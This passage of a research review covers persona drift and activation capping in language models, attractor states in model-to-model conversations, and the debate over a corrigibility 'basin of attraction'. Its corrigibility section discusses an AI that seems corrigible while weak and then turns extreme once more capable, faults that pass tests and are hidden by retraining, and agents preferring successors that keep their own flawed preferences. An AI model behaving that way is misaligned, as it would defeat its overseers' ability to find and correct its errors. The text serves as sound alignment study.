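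*Activation capping* sets a minimum position on the axis and raises the model's activity to that minimum whenever it falls below. This cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent on prompts that assigned harmful characters, without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks. However, capping limits activity in only one direction. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) also found that minimums calibrated in English didn't transfer to other languages.

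In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 long working sessions with coding agents. They copied each session at several points and asked the copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. They then compared the answers with those given after meaningless filler text of the same length. After real sessions, many models stated personal preferences that they would normally disclaim. This shift often appeared at the first point measured and didn't grow steadily afterwards, so it was bounded over these sessions. But the models didn't return to their usual manner on their own, and compressing the history didn't reliably reset them. Inserting a single exchange that reminded the model of its role restored its usual manner in nearly all the models tested, although placebo tests suggest the exchange works as a general reset of tone.

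Reminders were less effective at maintaining assigned personas in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026). Over simulated conversations, the average persona score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 without reminders, and from 26.3 to 13.2 when prompts repeated the whole persona on a fixed schedule. Instructions aimed at the behaviour that had slipped reduced the rate of decline by 87 per cent but didn't reverse the drift.

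The choice of baseline can decide whether a change in an agent's behavior counts as drift or recovery. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines agents that keep an assigned character across sessions but sometimes slip back into the default assistant. The person who assigned the character would see this as drift, even though it counts as recovery when the default assistant is the baseline.

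Conversations between models can converge on states that nobody chose. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. When copies of one model debated each other, their text embeddings started in a region shared by all models and ended in a region characteristic of that model. In mixed pairs, Claude Haiku pulled its partners strongly towards its own region, while GPT-4.1 nano was easy to pull. Ko and Geiping also cite Anthropic's finding that more than 90 per cent of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved through philosophy and mutual gratitude to a "spiritual bliss" state of near-wordless symbols. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, reached a similar state within the first half of the dialogue and stayed there. These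 conversations converge reliably, but on a state that few people would choose as a baseline.

### Would a nearly aligned agent correct itself?

In all these experiments, the model stays the same while its situation changes. A separate claim covers cases where developers retrain a model or an AI system helps design its successor. Each step then produces a new agent, and the gap is the difference between what that agent wants and what its overseers want. We can learn little about this gap from GPT-5.1's return to its investment goal, because the experiment never changed the model.

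Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) calls an agent corrigible if it helps people find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. An ordinary agent would prefer successors that share its own preferences, so an error in those preferences would persist. In the recursion, λ would be 1 and new errors would add up. A corrigible agent would prefer successors that share the overseer's preferences. It needs only a rough idea of those preferences, because even a rough idea includes the wish to have errors fixed. That would put λ below 1. Christiano concludes that corrigibility has a "broad basin of attraction", so developers need to get close to it but don't have to get it exactly right.

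This allows for only limited errors, as does contraction that holds only near a baseline. If the basin has radius R, each generation can add an error of at most (1−λ)R. Christiano compares the successive systems to walkers at the bottom of a ravine, who stay on course unless they jump to a different part of the landscape. He concedes that some small changes to a mind would be such a jump, and that the argument is far from formal. He hopes to design agents for which the likely changes are harmless.

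Christiano also answers Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who objects that an AI system might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then behave in extreme ways once it becomes more intelligent and reconsiders the principle it was following. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how the agent reasons, rather than being a principle that it examines and might reject. But he grants that corrigibility learned from examples could fail in unfamiliar conditions.

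Gillen (2025) bases an objection on those conditions in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. A shipbuilder who can test only on a lake will soon fix every leak that appears there, but the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Developers likewise test AI systems before they have done years of research, improved themselves and thought hard about their own motives. Once the visible faults are fixed, the tests no longer show what else is wrong. Retraining may also hide a fault without removing its cause. In the recursion, λ may be well below 1 for errors that tests reveal and equal to 1 for the rest.

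A commenter replied that a corrigible agent could report problems when it first encounters them, before they change its goals. Another pointed out that people often lose their religion in stages and could mention their doubts along the way. Gillen accepts that this can happen but expects many such changes to be too fast or too messy to catch. Gillen thinks this approach is nearly guaranteed to fail, but that is hard to justify from a rough personal count of the flaws that could pass every test. The argument for the basin isn't based on a measured λ either.

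Even if agents converged to their overseers' preferences, those preferences might be the wrong target. Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, points out that overseers may hold mistaken values and have little interest in arguments against them. Christiano's argument would therefore depend on a second basin, in which people and their AI systems together move towards better values. If that basin exists, it would also help AI systems that try to learn human values directly, which weakens the case for preferring corrigibility. One commenter suggested that the basin may be wide in some directions and narrow in others, so the outcome would depend heavily on how carefully people proceed. Another argued that corrigibility at least reduces the risk of fixing the wrong values permanently. Dai replied that overseers who don't want to reconsider their beliefs could still make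 them permanent.
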